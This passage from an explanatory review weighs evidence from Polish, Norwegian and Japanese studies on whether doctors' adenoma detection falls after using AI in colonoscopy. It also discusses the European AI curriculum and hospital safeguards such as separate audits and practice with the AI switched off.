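On AI-on days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% on AI-off days and 28.4% before the AI arrived, although both differences from the AI-on rate could be due to chance. As a rough check, if the doctors had slackened only when the AI was off, they should have beaten their old rate when it was on. So either they searched less on AI-on days too, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would lower the rate on both kinds of day even if the doctors hadn't changed.

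Budzyń and colleagues use the same figures to argue that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors treating the comparison group had become worse at working without it. Someone who looked only at the period after the AI arrived would likewise think it had raised detection by 3 percentage points. Exaggeration in the trials would help to explain why routine practice shows less benefit. Zhou objects that the argument depends on whether the doctors in each trial had already been using AI, which someone would have to check.

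### Less effort or less skill

If the AI did cause at least part of the fall, the doctors may have lost skill or may only have searched less carefully.

A lasting loss of skill seems unlikely in Poland. The doctors had decades of practice and had used the AI for about three months, during which they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this to dismiss the idea that the doctors' skills were changing regardless of the AI, but it applies equally to rapid deskilling. Their own explanation is that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible without it, which mostly describes a drop in effort. They also cite a finding that viewers' eyes travelled less when polyp-detection software was on.

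Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any bad habits would have been at their strongest. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their habits may have recovered. On this view, using AI does make doctors worse at unaided detection, but only temporarily.

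The Japanese study counts against that explanation, because its doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI for three years, with no decline in detection. General improvement could have hidden a loss of effort, but only if it was large enough to offset it. The Japanese centre may also have differed in its patients, its software or how closely its doctors watched their detection rates.

Norway could also have missed a real effect, for several reasons:

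- The study counted only polyps of at least 5 mm. If doctors who search less carefully mainly miss smaller growths, as the Polish figures hint, this measure would show little change.
- The AI didn't help the experienced doctors while it was on. Some may have ignored it, and people who ignore a detector have little reason to become dependent on it.
- The analysis treated everything after the AI's removal as one phase. Carelessness that lasted a few weeks would make little difference to an average over several months.

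With about a thousand colonoscopies by experienced Norwegian doctors in each phase, the study had roughly a nine in ten chance of detecting a fall of 6 percentage points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. Both estimates are rough, and accounting for differences between doctors would lower them.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and the Norwegian one for experienced doctors from 0.76 to 1.12, so a true value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both. An odds ratio in that range would lower a rate of 28% by about two to five percentage points. The difference between the two odds ratios also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This comparison is only approximate because the studies counted different things, but the Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one.

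Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study more favourably in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skills. When software reliably detects polyps, doctors can spend less time scanning each picture and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong.

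The Polish data don't support this idea, though it is reasonable. If doctors had used their attention better, they should have found more adenomas with the AI on than before it was introduced, and they didn't. The study couldn't measure other possible benefits, such as better decisions about treatment.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish study didn't count them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the loss could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. In a third letter, Kyle Lam raises the possible effect on less experienced doctors. The three accept that this is important and that their data didn't test it. They describe the whole study as a way of generating hypotheses, which is more cautious than some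 of the commentary on it.

### The European curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its AI curriculum in December 2025. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, led the group that wrote it. The curriculum consists of six statements:

- Doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy before they use AI.
- They need a basic understanding of how AI works.
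- Educational programmes should include practice with approved systems.
- Doctors should know about the biases that affect people who work with AI, including the tendency to reject a system after seeing it make a mistake.
- Training should teach them not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions.
- Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

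At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each statement, but the statements have no other support. The group had planned to grade the evidence but found too few prospective studies. Mori and colleagues say that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, has tested training in how to interact with AI. They also make no recommendation about when trainees should start using AI, although this may be the most important question for preventing a failure to learn.

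Some related evidence suggests that awareness won't be enough. Kunar and Watson's mild warning had no detectable effect, and a language model's wrong suggestions still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The curriculum's list of remedies for over-reliance also includes fewer false alarms, less mental load and clearer explanations of the AI's output. These are sensible goals, but they mostly concern wrong marks, so a doctor who has stopped looking at unmarked areas needs a different remedy.

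The sixth statement is more practical. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital might stop using the AI if monitoring shows unwanted effects, and may need a period without AI to judge its doctors' own ability fairly. Pedersen and colleagues' third phase was such a period.

### Safeguards in hospitals

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to keep separate records of detection with and without AI. In a combined rate, good results with the AI could hide worse results without it.

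A hospital that keeps separate records would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI and another 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. Most of the Norwegian doctors did between 80 and 260 in a phase, so an audit of one doctor would usually be too small to detect such a fall. A large hospital could audit all its doctors together, and several hospitals could pool their records. They should also record withdrawal times and the reason for each colonoscopy, or they will have the same trouble as the Polish team in working out what caused a change.

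The other common proposal is regular practice with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest it for all doctors, either on patients or in simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees. If AI helps as much as it did in COLO-DETECT, doctors practising without it would miss an adenoma that AI would have helped to find in about eight of every 100 patients, but if it helps as little as it did at Stanford, patients would lose nothing. Simulated examinations avoid this risk but leave out much of the real work, especially if the doctor only watches a video.

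Nobody has tested whether regular practice without AI prevents a decline, and the indirect evidence from existing studies is conflicting. After the Polish clinics introduced the software, doctors still did almost half of the colonoscopies without it, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, switching it off regularly wasn't enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also did much of their work without AI, but their detection didn't fall. Whether practice helps may depend on feedback, as the learning experiments suggest. A doctor who misses a polyp while working without AI normally never finds out, but the software could record what it would have marked and show the doctor afterwards.

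Of the procedures tested in large trials, MASAI's comes closest to a safeguard, because the radiologists read every image before they saw any marks on it. The trial supports using the whole procedure to screen for breast cancer. It didn't test whether reading first helps radiologists stay good at working without AI, and a radiologist who already knows the AI's risk score isn't reading entirely without its help.
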